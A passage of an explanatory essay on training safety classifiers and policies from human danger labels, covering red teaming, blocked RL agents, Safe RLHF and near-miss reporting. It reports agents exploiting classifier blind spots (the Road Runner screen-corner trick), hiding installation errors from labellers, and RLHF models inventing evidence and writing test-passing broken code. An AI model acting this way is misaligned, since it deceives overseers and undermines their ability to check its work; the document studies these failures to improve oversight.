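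One of the researchers used the same tool with a different approach. After about an hour, the researcher had a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the classifier let it through. The classifier still had blatant failures, but the contractors had mostly not been finding them.

Redwood later said that its first announcement of the project had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor removed the worst failures. In a follow-up test with an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier rated more than 99% of held-out passages made with the tool as harmless, although labellers had marked most of them injurious. It had evidently learned little from the similar passages in its training data. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising the contractors' style and rating it as more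 dangerous, without getting better at recognising injuries.

The team attributed this to several choices. It used a small classifier. It told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, which drew them towards borderline cases. It also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. Redwood proposed rewarding the most blatant failures and retraining much more often. It did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, which seems fair because a second attempt could change many of these choices.

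A better-run project would still have to assume, as Ziegler and colleagues openly do, that an overseer can recognise a catastrophe in any training example, even if checking every output after release would cost too much. This is reasonable for exploding hearts, but not for a drug interaction that the overseer has never heard of.

### Would more varied or automated red teams help?

More varied red teams would probably find more dangers. Anthropic's staff thought of attacks that 324 crowd workers had not submitted, and Redwood's researchers found worse failures than its contractors did. Neither comparison was a controlled experiment, and both groups of insiders knew the system well, so familiarity may have mattered more than variety. Experts from outside computer science have a further advantage, because a pharmacist who can recognise a bad answer about medicines is also more likely to think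 of the question that leads to it.

Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 described red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and automated red teams can try far more prompts than people can. But an automated search needs some signal that it has succeeded. Redwood tried to train a language model to attack its injury classifier and gave up, partly because it lacked such a signal. A model that recognised injuries better than the best classifier could have supplied one, but the researchers reasoned that they could then use that model's ability as the classifier itself. They had instead rewarded the attacker for passages on which two classifiers disagreed, but it often produced false alarms rather than missed injuries, and its passages became repetitive.

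Automated red teaming is still a good way to look for dangers that its judge can recognise. A judge such as a panel of specialists, or a large model with reference books to consult, can be too slow or expensive to check every message in use but good enough to guide a search and label the results. If the judge can't recognise a danger, it won't reward the search for finding examples, and a training set built from the results could be worse than one with no examples of that danger.

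Suppose an automated red team produces 1,000 answers recommending the deadly drug combination, and the judge recognises the danger in only 50 of them. A classifier trained on all 1,000 would again score such answers at about 0.05. If the developer kept only the attacks judged successful, the training set would include the 50 answers labelled unsafe and leave out the 950 mistakenly labelled safe, so the classifier would correctly learn that such answers are unsafe. But if the judge also wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 careful warnings about the same medicines, those warnings would enter the training set as unsafe examples too, and the classifier would have no evidence that the answers are deadly and the warnings harmless.

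Developers therefore have good reason to store the apparently failed attacks, but keep them out of training until someone with different expertise has checked a random sample. If a pharmacist finds the drug combination in that sample, the developer can search the rest for similar answers and relabel them. This gives automated red teams some value even with a weak judge, because a dangerous answer that nobody recognised can still be checked later. However, a random sample will probably miss a danger that occurs only a few times among millions of answers.

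## What happens when a policy is trained against human danger labels?

A red team looks for dangerous answers that a safety classifier passes, so that people can label them. Training a policy against the same classifier is a similar search, but the dangerous answers that pass become the system's normal behaviour.

Suppose an agent can carry out a task in 1,000 ways, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier recognises 99 of the dangerous ways and flags no safe ones. If the agent picked a way at random, the classifier would let a dangerous one through once in 1,000 attempts. But the unrecognised way may be a short cut that earns more reward than any other. If so, a policy trained by reinforcement learning to earn reward while avoiding flagged actions will eventually take the short cut nearly every time, because the policy tries many actions during training and the high-scoring ones become more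 frequent. The classifier is still right about 999 of the 1,000 ways, so its accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how well it will constrain a policy.

### A person who blocks catastrophes

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train agents to play Atari games without a single catastrophe. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because the agent has to try a harmful action before it can learn to avoid it. The researchers therefore had a human labeller watch the screen and check each action the agent proposed before it reached the game. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the labeller replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Software recorded every proposed action and whether the labeller had blocked it.

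Two of the researchers did the blocking for about the first 4.5 hours of training, with the games slowed down. They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and set its threshold to let through as few catastrophes as possible. The Blocker replaced them for another 12 to 24 hours of training, with the games at full speed.

Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose one event in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Changing the agent's action at the last moment could prevent any of these, so the labeller needed no skill at the games.

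Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A classifier trained on human labels can therefore stop even an agent that seeks out the danger, at least when the danger is as simple as a paddle's position on a screen.

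Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that, after the human phase, received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the reason seemed to be forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. It stopped choosing such actions only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its most probable action. Further training can undo what a policy has learned about avoiding danger, which is one reason to keep a filter running after that learning.

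### The Road Runner exploit

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while running from a coyote. Agents were already known to exploit the game by dying at a precise moment, which makes it repeat part of the first level. An agent can earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The catastrophe therefore raised the agent's score, which gave it a reason to find a version that the Blocker would allow.

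At first the Blocker stopped the usual trick and deaths were rare. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it. The screen looks different when the agent is there, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to intervene.

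The researchers then searched the 20,000 frames of training data for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from one death in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Without oversight, the rate was one in 200.

The researchers found some of the wrong labels by looking at frames where the Blocker's prediction differed from the human label. The Blocker had evidently learned enough from the correct labels to expose some of the incorrect ones, so in this limited sense it was more reliable than its labellers. The labellers could see these mistakes once they looked again, but twenty minutes of checking would not have helped with a danger they didn't recognise. The Blocker was still imperfect after the checking, and the agent still died occasionally.

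### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated how much human time their method needs:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives a little over four hours. The figure is low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

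0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds,

or about 110 days without a break, to teach a classifier where a paddle may go.

Even this may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that the labeller notices every catastrophe. The 120 examples would be scattered among 12 million observations, and people miss far more targets when they are rare. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and that watching those frames would take at least a year.

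One of their suggestions was to make agents look for catastrophes early, so that a labeller sees many in a short time. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, did this inside a learned simulation. Contractors explored a three-dimensional arena for 160 hours while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained a model to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions. A person then watched clips generated by this model and drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was. The researchers used these curves to train a reward model.

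The researchers next generated clips that the reward model scored as especially good or bad, and had a person judge those too. The person then had a chance to see and correct exploits of the reward model's mistakes before the agent acted in the real arena. All this feedback took only ten hours. The agent had to collect apples without falling off an edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. In the edge version, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, and the agent ate two of the three apples on average. Most of the remaining unsafe events were slips by the contractors as they explored.

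This is a more promising answer to the Road Runner problem than waiting 16 million frames for the agent to find an exploit. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on a person recognising the danger in a clip. It also depends on a simulation good enough to show that danger.

### Language models and repeated labelling

Dai and colleagues ran Safe RLHF, which limits a language model's average danger cost, for three rounds and trained a new cost model for each. The first cost model matched the crowd workers' safe-or-unsafe labels on 95.62% of test answers. The second and third matched only 84.54% and 85.88%, perhaps because fewer of the answers were obviously harmful by then.

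The last policy was therefore trained against a cost model that was wrong about roughly one test answer in seven. The policy could have exploited many such mistakes, but crowd workers judged only 2.45% of its answers harmful. Both people and GPT-4 also rated it more helpful than the original model.

Repeated labelling probably helped. Before each round, crowd workers labelled new answers from the model in training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. If the policy had learned a trick that the cost model missed but people could recognise, correctly labelled examples of it could enter the next round's training data. Saunders and colleagues had proposed several phases of human oversight for the same reason. Their own Blocker learned from a single phase of oversight at the start, before the agent had discovered the corner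 of the screen.

The form of the labels mattered too. Training reduced harm much less when Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost than when they used their cost model, which had also learned from rankings of which answer was more harmful. The rankings may help because they distinguish a slightly harmful answer from a very harmful one, which gives the policy a direction to improve in.

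### Which step was to blame?

Safe RLHF gives one cost to a whole answer in a single exchange. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a label on the full sequence, called a trajectory, does not show which step made it unsafe. Labelling every step would be slow, so researchers have looked for ways to identify the unsafe steps from fewer labels.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show the labeller a trajectory and then divide it into segments. The labeller marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. But for a thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, that product is about 0.00004, and training on such small numbers is unstable.

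The researchers therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. If a step appears g times in segments marked safe and b times in segments marked unsafe, the classifier's best estimate of the probability that the step is safe is

g / (g + b).

The method scores each step by the fraction of segments containing it that are labelled safe, and treats the step as dangerous if its score is below one half. Suppose a car brakes gently in 100 segments, 30 of which are labelled unsafe because they also contain a collision. Gentle braking scores 0.7 and counts as safe. The collisions occur only in unsafe segments, so they score zero. The method can wrongly count a harmless action as dangerous if that action usually comes just before a collision.

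This makes the learned cost too high but never too low. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. The proof assumes enough feedback to cover every state, and a labeller who never marks an unsafe segment safe. If labellers miss a danger with probability m, and nothing else in the segment is unsafe, then a share m of the danger's appearances will be in segments marked safe. The method will count the danger as safe when m is above one half, which is also when a majority vote fails.

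In simulated tasks, Chirra and colleagues replaced the human labeller with a script that had access to the true cost. Their agents came within about 80% of the performance of an agent trained on the true cost in seven of 11 tasks. In the four hardest tasks, and in a set of driving scenarios, the script had to label every step separately, so those experiments didn't test whether the method can identify which steps in a long segment were unsafe.

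The method also needs fewer labels because it asks labellers only about trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states. This might have shown a labeller the Road Runner exploit sooner, since the corner of the screen looked new. It would help less with a danger in familiar surroundings that labellers had already judged safe.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) needs even less information. The labeller accepts or rejects a whole trajectory, or the part up to some checkpoint. The developer need not know how unsafe each step is, or the total at which a trajectory becomes unsafe. A neural network reads the trajectory in order and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to any point is the estimated probability that the agent has not yet broken the unstated rule. This product never rises, because the method assumes that later good behaviour can't undo a violation.

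For example, four steps might receive factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.2 and 0.97. Their product is 0.19, so the network predicts that the labeller will reject the trajectory, mostly because of the third step. The method turns the factors into costs that can be added by taking the negative logarithm of each, which gives 0.01, 0.02, 1.61 and 0.03. If the developer wants labellers to accept at least 90% of trajectories, the method limits the average total cost per trajectory to −log 0.9, or about 0.105. Standard methods for constrained policies can then use these costs directly. This limit is slightly stricter than the 90% requirement, so a policy that meets it will also meet the requirement if the network's estimates are right.

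Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, with labels generated from a known cost that was hidden from the method. In the eight tasks they report in most detail, the average cost stayed under the hidden limit after 2,749 to 5,830 labelled trajectories per task. A simpler method with the same information used 6,000 or 12,000 trajectories and exceeded the limit in several tasks. The costs tended to peak near when the agent crossed the limit. In a small test with real human labels, a person judged whether a simulated runner had fallen. With 100 labelled trajectories per run, the method led to fewer violations than the simpler method or that of Chirra and colleagues.

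Both ways of assigning blame tend to put little of it on a step that often appears in approved trajectories. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it can fail badly if the labeller sees only some of the consequences. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes an important file, and the log shows a warning for only some of these deletions. The labeller rejects the logs with a warning and approves the others. Deletions then appear in both approved and rejected trajectories, but warnings appear only in rejected ones. Either method could therefore put most of the blame on the warning, and the policy could reduce its penalty by deleting files without triggering a warning.

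### Rewarding what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its model of partial observation, the policy sees everything, while the labeller sees only part of it. The labeller forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever trajectory seems better on average under that belief.

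Let G be the true value of a trajectory, and let G_obs be the value that the labeller expects after seeing the visible part. The labeller's two possible errors are

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs).

If what the labeller sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise, then standard training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which is the policy that looks best to the labeller.

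Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, neither of which requires the policy to intend anything. Both compare the policy with a reference policy, such as the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the reference policy and labellers overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if it is truly worse than the reference policy but labellers underestimate it less, as when an agent wastes effort proving it has done nothing wrong.

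The main example is an agent that installs software while the labeller reads a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip for general computing. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that hides error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points, because the user would rather know about it.

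If the installation fails and the agent hides the error, the log shows only that the driver was installed. The log looks exactly the same if the agent stopped after the driver. Suppose the labeller thinks these two explanations equally likely. The first has a true value of 1 − 6 = −5 and the second has a value of 1, so the labeller values the log at −2. If CUDA has an even chance of installing successfully, the agent's choices compare as follows:

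| After installing the driver, the agent | True average value | Average value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy shows errors, but training selects the one that hides them. When an installation fails and its errors are hidden, the labeller overestimates the result by 3 points. This happens half the time, so the average overestimation is 1.5 points, compared with zero for the policy that shows errors. This is deceptive inflation. The agent gains nothing from hiding a success. In this example the labeller already suspects that errors may be hidden, but hiding would become unattractive only if the labeller believed, with a probability above 5/6, that an installation failed when its log shows no errors.

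More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing successfully, and the labeller is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is truly worth 1 point, but the labeller values stopping at −4.4 because it looks like a probable hidden failure. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, both in truth and to the labeller, who rates hiding errors slightly lower at −2.86. Training therefore selects an open attempt that will probably fail, because the labeller rates it above either option that leaves a silent log.

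Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason fits in one line. For any policy,

average G_obs = average G + average overestimation − average underestimation.

The selected policy has a higher average G_obs than the truly best policy but a lower average G, so it must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation.

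The theorem does not establish how large the loss will be or how often real systems are in this situation. It also assumes that training finds the best-looking policy and that labellers follow a simple formula to choose between trajectories. Real labellers are less consistent, though Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The proof concerns comparisons instead of safe-or-unsafe labels, but a cost model trained on what labellers can see in a log would give a policy much the same incentive to keep dangers out of the log.

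### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect with real people. In one task, language models answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for their answers. In the other, they wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. The researchers compared these verdicts with gold labels from people who worked without a time limit.

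For the reading task, the researchers trained a small language model twice, once with a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments and once with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. For programming, they had no large set of human judgements. Their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward matched individual evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators' judgements matched one another.

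Training made people more likely to approve the models' output, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly improved its correctness. People also became much worse at rejecting wrong output:

| Task and reward | Wrong output approved before training | After training | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, reward from chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
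| Programming, reward from simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't simply reflect a change in which questions it could answer. The evaluators hadn't become careless either. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

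The trained reading model was better at inventing plausible evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes started in support of one answer and ended in support of the other, which exposed the error. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer functions and more complicated logic. People found this code harder to read and relied more on tests, but badly broken programs could pass all the tests they wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

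Wen and colleagues also ran the same kind of training with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, so the gap between the reward and the truth probably caused the problem.

These labels concern correctness, and people may be better or worse at spotting danger than at spotting wrong answers. The models were also small, and the time limits made checking difficult. But danger labellers work under time pressure too, and some wrong answers, such as confident medical misinformation, are dangerous. The evaluators in this study could see the whole passage or program, so a policy can learn to exploit limited time and skill as well as missing information. Lang and colleagues cite the study as evidence for something like deceptive inflation.

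Developers may not find the problem through spot checks, because the same output can mislead them too. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic method that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it was little better than guessing on the programs from their study.

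### Allowing for what the labeller believed

If developers knew what a labeller had believed, they could interpret the label differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Lang and Forré, illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball. A training system that accounted for this mistake could treat the feedback as evidence that people like grasping, and stop rewarding the hand for blocking the camera's view.

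Lang and colleagues worked out when such a correction can succeed. Even with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the labeller's beliefs, some differences in value may never affect the labeller's choices. They call these undetermined differences the ambiguity. If there is no ambiguity, the feedback determines the true value of every trajectory, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the best policy. Small errors in the model of the labeller's beliefs then cause only small errors in the result.

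The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. A system can therefore learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the feedback. If the labeller thinks they are equally likely, a value of 11 for both fits the feedback perfectly, but so do values of 1 for success without the command and 21 for success with it. A system that settled on the second pair would learn to hide errors, even with a correct model of the labeller's beliefs.

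The researchers tried the correction on four small simulated cases in which standard training had chosen the wrong policy, and it led to the right policy in three. It failed in the CUDA example with even odds, where the agent still hid its errors. It worked in the version with a 10% chance of success, but the researchers attributed this to luck because the ambiguity was still there. The other two successes came from an example with no ambiguity.

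Nobody can write down a labeller's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, which is a larger obstacle. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of a limited number of features, such as "the task succeeded" or "a file was deleted", and that the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its features. The ambiguity disappears if the labeller's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate the features that can occur together.

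Suppose a labeller gives 5 points to a log that shows a successful task, and −3 to a log that shows a successful task and a deleted file, so the deletion must be worth −8. The labeller would also give 5 to a successful task with a hidden deletion, and the developer can now correct that score to −3. But if no log ever shows a deletion, and the labeller never suspects one, the developer can't learn from the feedback how bad deletions are. Labellers therefore need to see at least some examples where the danger is visible.

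The developer may not know which features the labeller uses. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace an exact model of the labeller if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the exact model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain most of the concepts people use. They report no experiments with this proposal.

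To make the correction, the developer also has to know what really happened. In the deleted-file example, the developer could learn this from a complete record of the agent's actions. In the example of the deadly drug combination, a labeller's "safe" could mean that the advice would be fine if the two medicines didn't interact. A developer who knew that they do interact could interpret the label correctly, but would have to learn about the interaction from another source.

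## What can near misses add to labels of harm?

A developer can sometimes learn from a near miss about a danger that its labellers overlooked. Suppose a chatbot recommends the deadly drug combination, and the user, who already takes one of the medicines, goes to buy the other. The pharmacist asks what else the user takes and refuses to sell it. If either of them reports this to the developer, the report serves as a danger label based on knowledge the labellers lacked, and the developer gets it before anyone is poisoned.

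### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) divides the path to an accident into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as the chatbot's tendency to recommend the combination. A situation arises when the hazard combines with outside circumstances, such as when someone who takes one of the medicines asks for advice. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the refused sale. The last stage is a harm event, here a poisoning.

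Near misses are more common than accidents, so a developer can collect more of them. They also tend to lie near the boundary that a classifier has to learn. A car that stops just short of the one in front reveals much more about how late a driver can brake and still avoid a crash than a collision or an uneventful trip does.

Definitions of a near miss vary between fields. Road researchers usually require a rapid evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an incident, quoted by Georgetown University, is much broader. It includes anything short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation".

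### How many near misses are there for each accident?

The best-known ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He wrote in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Nobody can check these figures, because the records behind them have not survived. The 300 figure still appears in Wei and Heim, who cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harm. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm.

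Road studies give very different ratios. In the 100-Car study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded roughly a year of ordinary driving. It counted 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents, or about 11 near-crashes per crash.

A larger study, SHRP 2, followed about 3,400 American drivers between 2010 and 2013. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, report 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes from 5.5 million trip recordings, or fewer than two near-crashes per crash. However, 637 of the crashes were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb. Only 271 were serious enough that the driver would probably have had to report them to the police, and counting only those gives about ten near-crashes per crash. The team had also concentrated on finding crashes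 and expected that many more near-crashes remained undetected.

The ratio therefore depends heavily on what researchers count and how hard they look. A developer that received 300 near-miss reports couldn't conclude that one serious accident had happened or was about to.

Heinrich's ratio has also led people to believe that preventing minor events will prevent severe ones. This should work when both have the same causes. If they don't, a factory could prevent most falls on its stairs without making an explosion less likely, and a chatbot developer could eliminate thousands of mild insults without stopping the chatbot from recommending a dangerous drug combination.

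### Do near misses have the same causes as accidents?

In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) compared the two kinds of event using the 100-Car data. Every contributing factor they found in crashes also appeared in near-crashes. Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors, and near-crashes had 2.14. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash rate.

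Crashes and near-crashes differed most clearly in whether the driver reacted. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. When the conflict was with the vehicle in front, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only five of 14 crashes. The definition explains part of this difference, since a near-crash requires somebody to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues did not consider the difference an obstacle to studying risk factors, but it matters more for studying blind spots, because a collection of near-crashes consists mostly of dangers that somebody noticed in time.

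This may also help to explain a bias that Guo and colleagues found: every risk factor they tested looked less dangerous when they combined crashes with near-crashes than when they counted crashes alone. Suppose attentive drivers have 10 crashes and 100 near-crashes, while the same number of distracted drivers, over the same distance, have 30 crashes and 200 near-crashes. Distraction triples the number of crashes, but the combined count rises only from 110 to 230, which makes distraction look about twice as dangerous. The combined figure would be right if the ratio of crashes to near-crashes were the same in both groups, but distracted drivers crash in a larger share of their conflicts.

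Other researchers have reached different conclusions about whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. Jonasson, in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, found a severe discrepancy between rear-end crashes and rear-end near-crashes, and concluded that these crashes, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes to study events of high and moderate severity. According to *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as a warning sign, the validity of such substitutes depends on the research question.

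### Learning from crashes that did not happen

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, argue that crashes are too rare for a model to learn from them alone. Let N be the number of independent moments of driving that researchers observe, and p the probability of a crash in each, which Li and colleagues put between one in a billion and one in a million. The typical error in the estimated crash rate, as a share of the rate itself, is at least about

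1 / √(Np).

If p is the chance of a crash in any one moment, the expected number of crashes in N moments is Np. When p is one in a million, researchers need 100 million moments to see about 100 crashes and reduce the error in their estimate of p to 10%. When p is one in a billion, they need 100 billion moments.

Now let α be the probability of a near miss in each moment. If researchers count near misses as well, the error becomes about

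1 / √(N(p + α)).

With ten near misses per crash, the same 100 million moments contain about 1,100 events, and the error falls from 10% to 3%.

However, this is the error in the combined rate of crashes and near misses. To get the crash rate, researchers have to multiply by the share of events that are crashes. If they estimate that share from the same 100 crashes, the estimate has an error of about 9.5%, which brings the total error back to 10%. Near misses make the crash rate more precise only if researchers already know the share from elsewhere, and the road studies show how unstable it is. Near misses are more useful for finding out which conditions are dangerous, provided the share doesn't change too much between conditions.

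Li and colleagues propose going beyond recorded near misses by having AI generate variations on real traffic scenes, such as a slightly later reaction or a wetter road. They would use the scenes in which a model puts the probability of a crash above a threshold. This could supply examples that no driver has experienced. But if the model wrongly puts a dangerous scene below the threshold, that scene will be left out and the blind spot will remain. A common, simpler measure is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. However, Li and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how short this time must be to indicate danger, because countless encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to spare end safely.

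Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, tested what a model can learn from real crashes. They showed GPT-4o a photograph and a description of a traffic scene, together with a possible action such as merging left. The model had to call the action unsafe, safe, or reasonable, meaning both safe and something a sensible driver would choose. Human labels on 1,275 combinations of scene and action provided the standard. In some versions the model could consult similar past cases, drawn from ordinary driving records and about 1,400 government crash reports:

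| Past cases available | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving only | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crashes | 53% | 50% |

Crash reports made the model much better at recognising good driving. Without them, it often treated assertive but acceptable actions as dangerous. But the reports also increased the share of unsafe actions it missed from 28% to half, which would be a poor trade-off for a safety filter. Many of the new mistakes occurred when the retrieved crashes weren't very similar to the scene. Patrikar and colleagues suspect that the model treated the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence of safety, and expect a larger collection to reduce the problem. A version that also considered alternative actions before deciding kept the 53% and called fewer unsafe actions reasonable (24% instead of 36%).

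The experiment used crashes rather than near misses, and the model looked them up instead of training on them. The results suggest that records of failure can help a model distinguish safe from unsafe more precisely, but that gaps in those records can make it overconfident.

### When people take a near miss as proof of safety

People can make a similar mistake. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer. In their first study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure through luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In a later experiment, two groups saw the same data on past failures, but only one also received information about near misses.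 This information led people to choose the riskier option because it made the danger feel smaller.

*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin that found the same effect when people interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Escaping harm can be good evidence of safety if a safeguard worked as intended, but a lucky escape is weak evidence that the next occasion will be safe.

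The same habit would distort danger labels. Suppose an agent's way of deleting old files destroys something important one time in 20. A labeller who judges each deletion by its result will mark 95% of them safe. The labeller has reported every result correctly but has a miss rate of 0.95, far above the 0.5 at which a majority vote starts to fail.

Airlines take near misses more seriously than most industries do, but they still overlook some. Peter Madsen studied airline near misses with Dillon and Tinsley. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved their procedures after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when the signs of major risk were obvious. Madsen worried that near misses which seemed benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

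### Reports from people and events from sensors

The United States has collected voluntary reports from aviation workers since the 1970s through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no power to punish airlines, runs the system. NASA removes identifying details from each report. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use a report to take action against the person who sent it. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections and to the FAA's early consultation with the industry. The system has received more than two million reports, and some of its information was not available elsewhere.

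Copying the design has not always worked. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Even well-protected reporters can't report a danger that everyone on the scene overlooked, and a fall in the number of reports could mean either that fewer things are going wrong or that fewer people are paying attention. Collecting reports from people in different positions helps, because an air traffic controller may notice what a pilot missed. In their longer version, Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They also cite an estimate that FAA systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Coverage of near misses is probably lower, since a bird strike often leaves physical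 evidence.

Airlines also scan the data that aircraft record on routine flights for signs of trouble, such as a hard landing. This can reveal events that the crew didn't notice or preferred not to report. The SHRP 2 driving study used both approaches, so it gives some idea of how they compare. Software searched the recordings for a dozen kinds of warning sign, and drivers could press a button when something happened. People then checked the flagged events on video.

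The best automatic trigger, sharp braking, identified a genuine crash or conflict 22% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the swerve trigger and 15% for the button. The button's figure includes conflicts that the driver had only witnessed. Hankey and colleagues point out that if another car nearly hit the side of a participant's car, perhaps only the button would have recorded it, because the participant might not have braked or swerved. An automatic trigger doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it detects only what its designers chose to measure.

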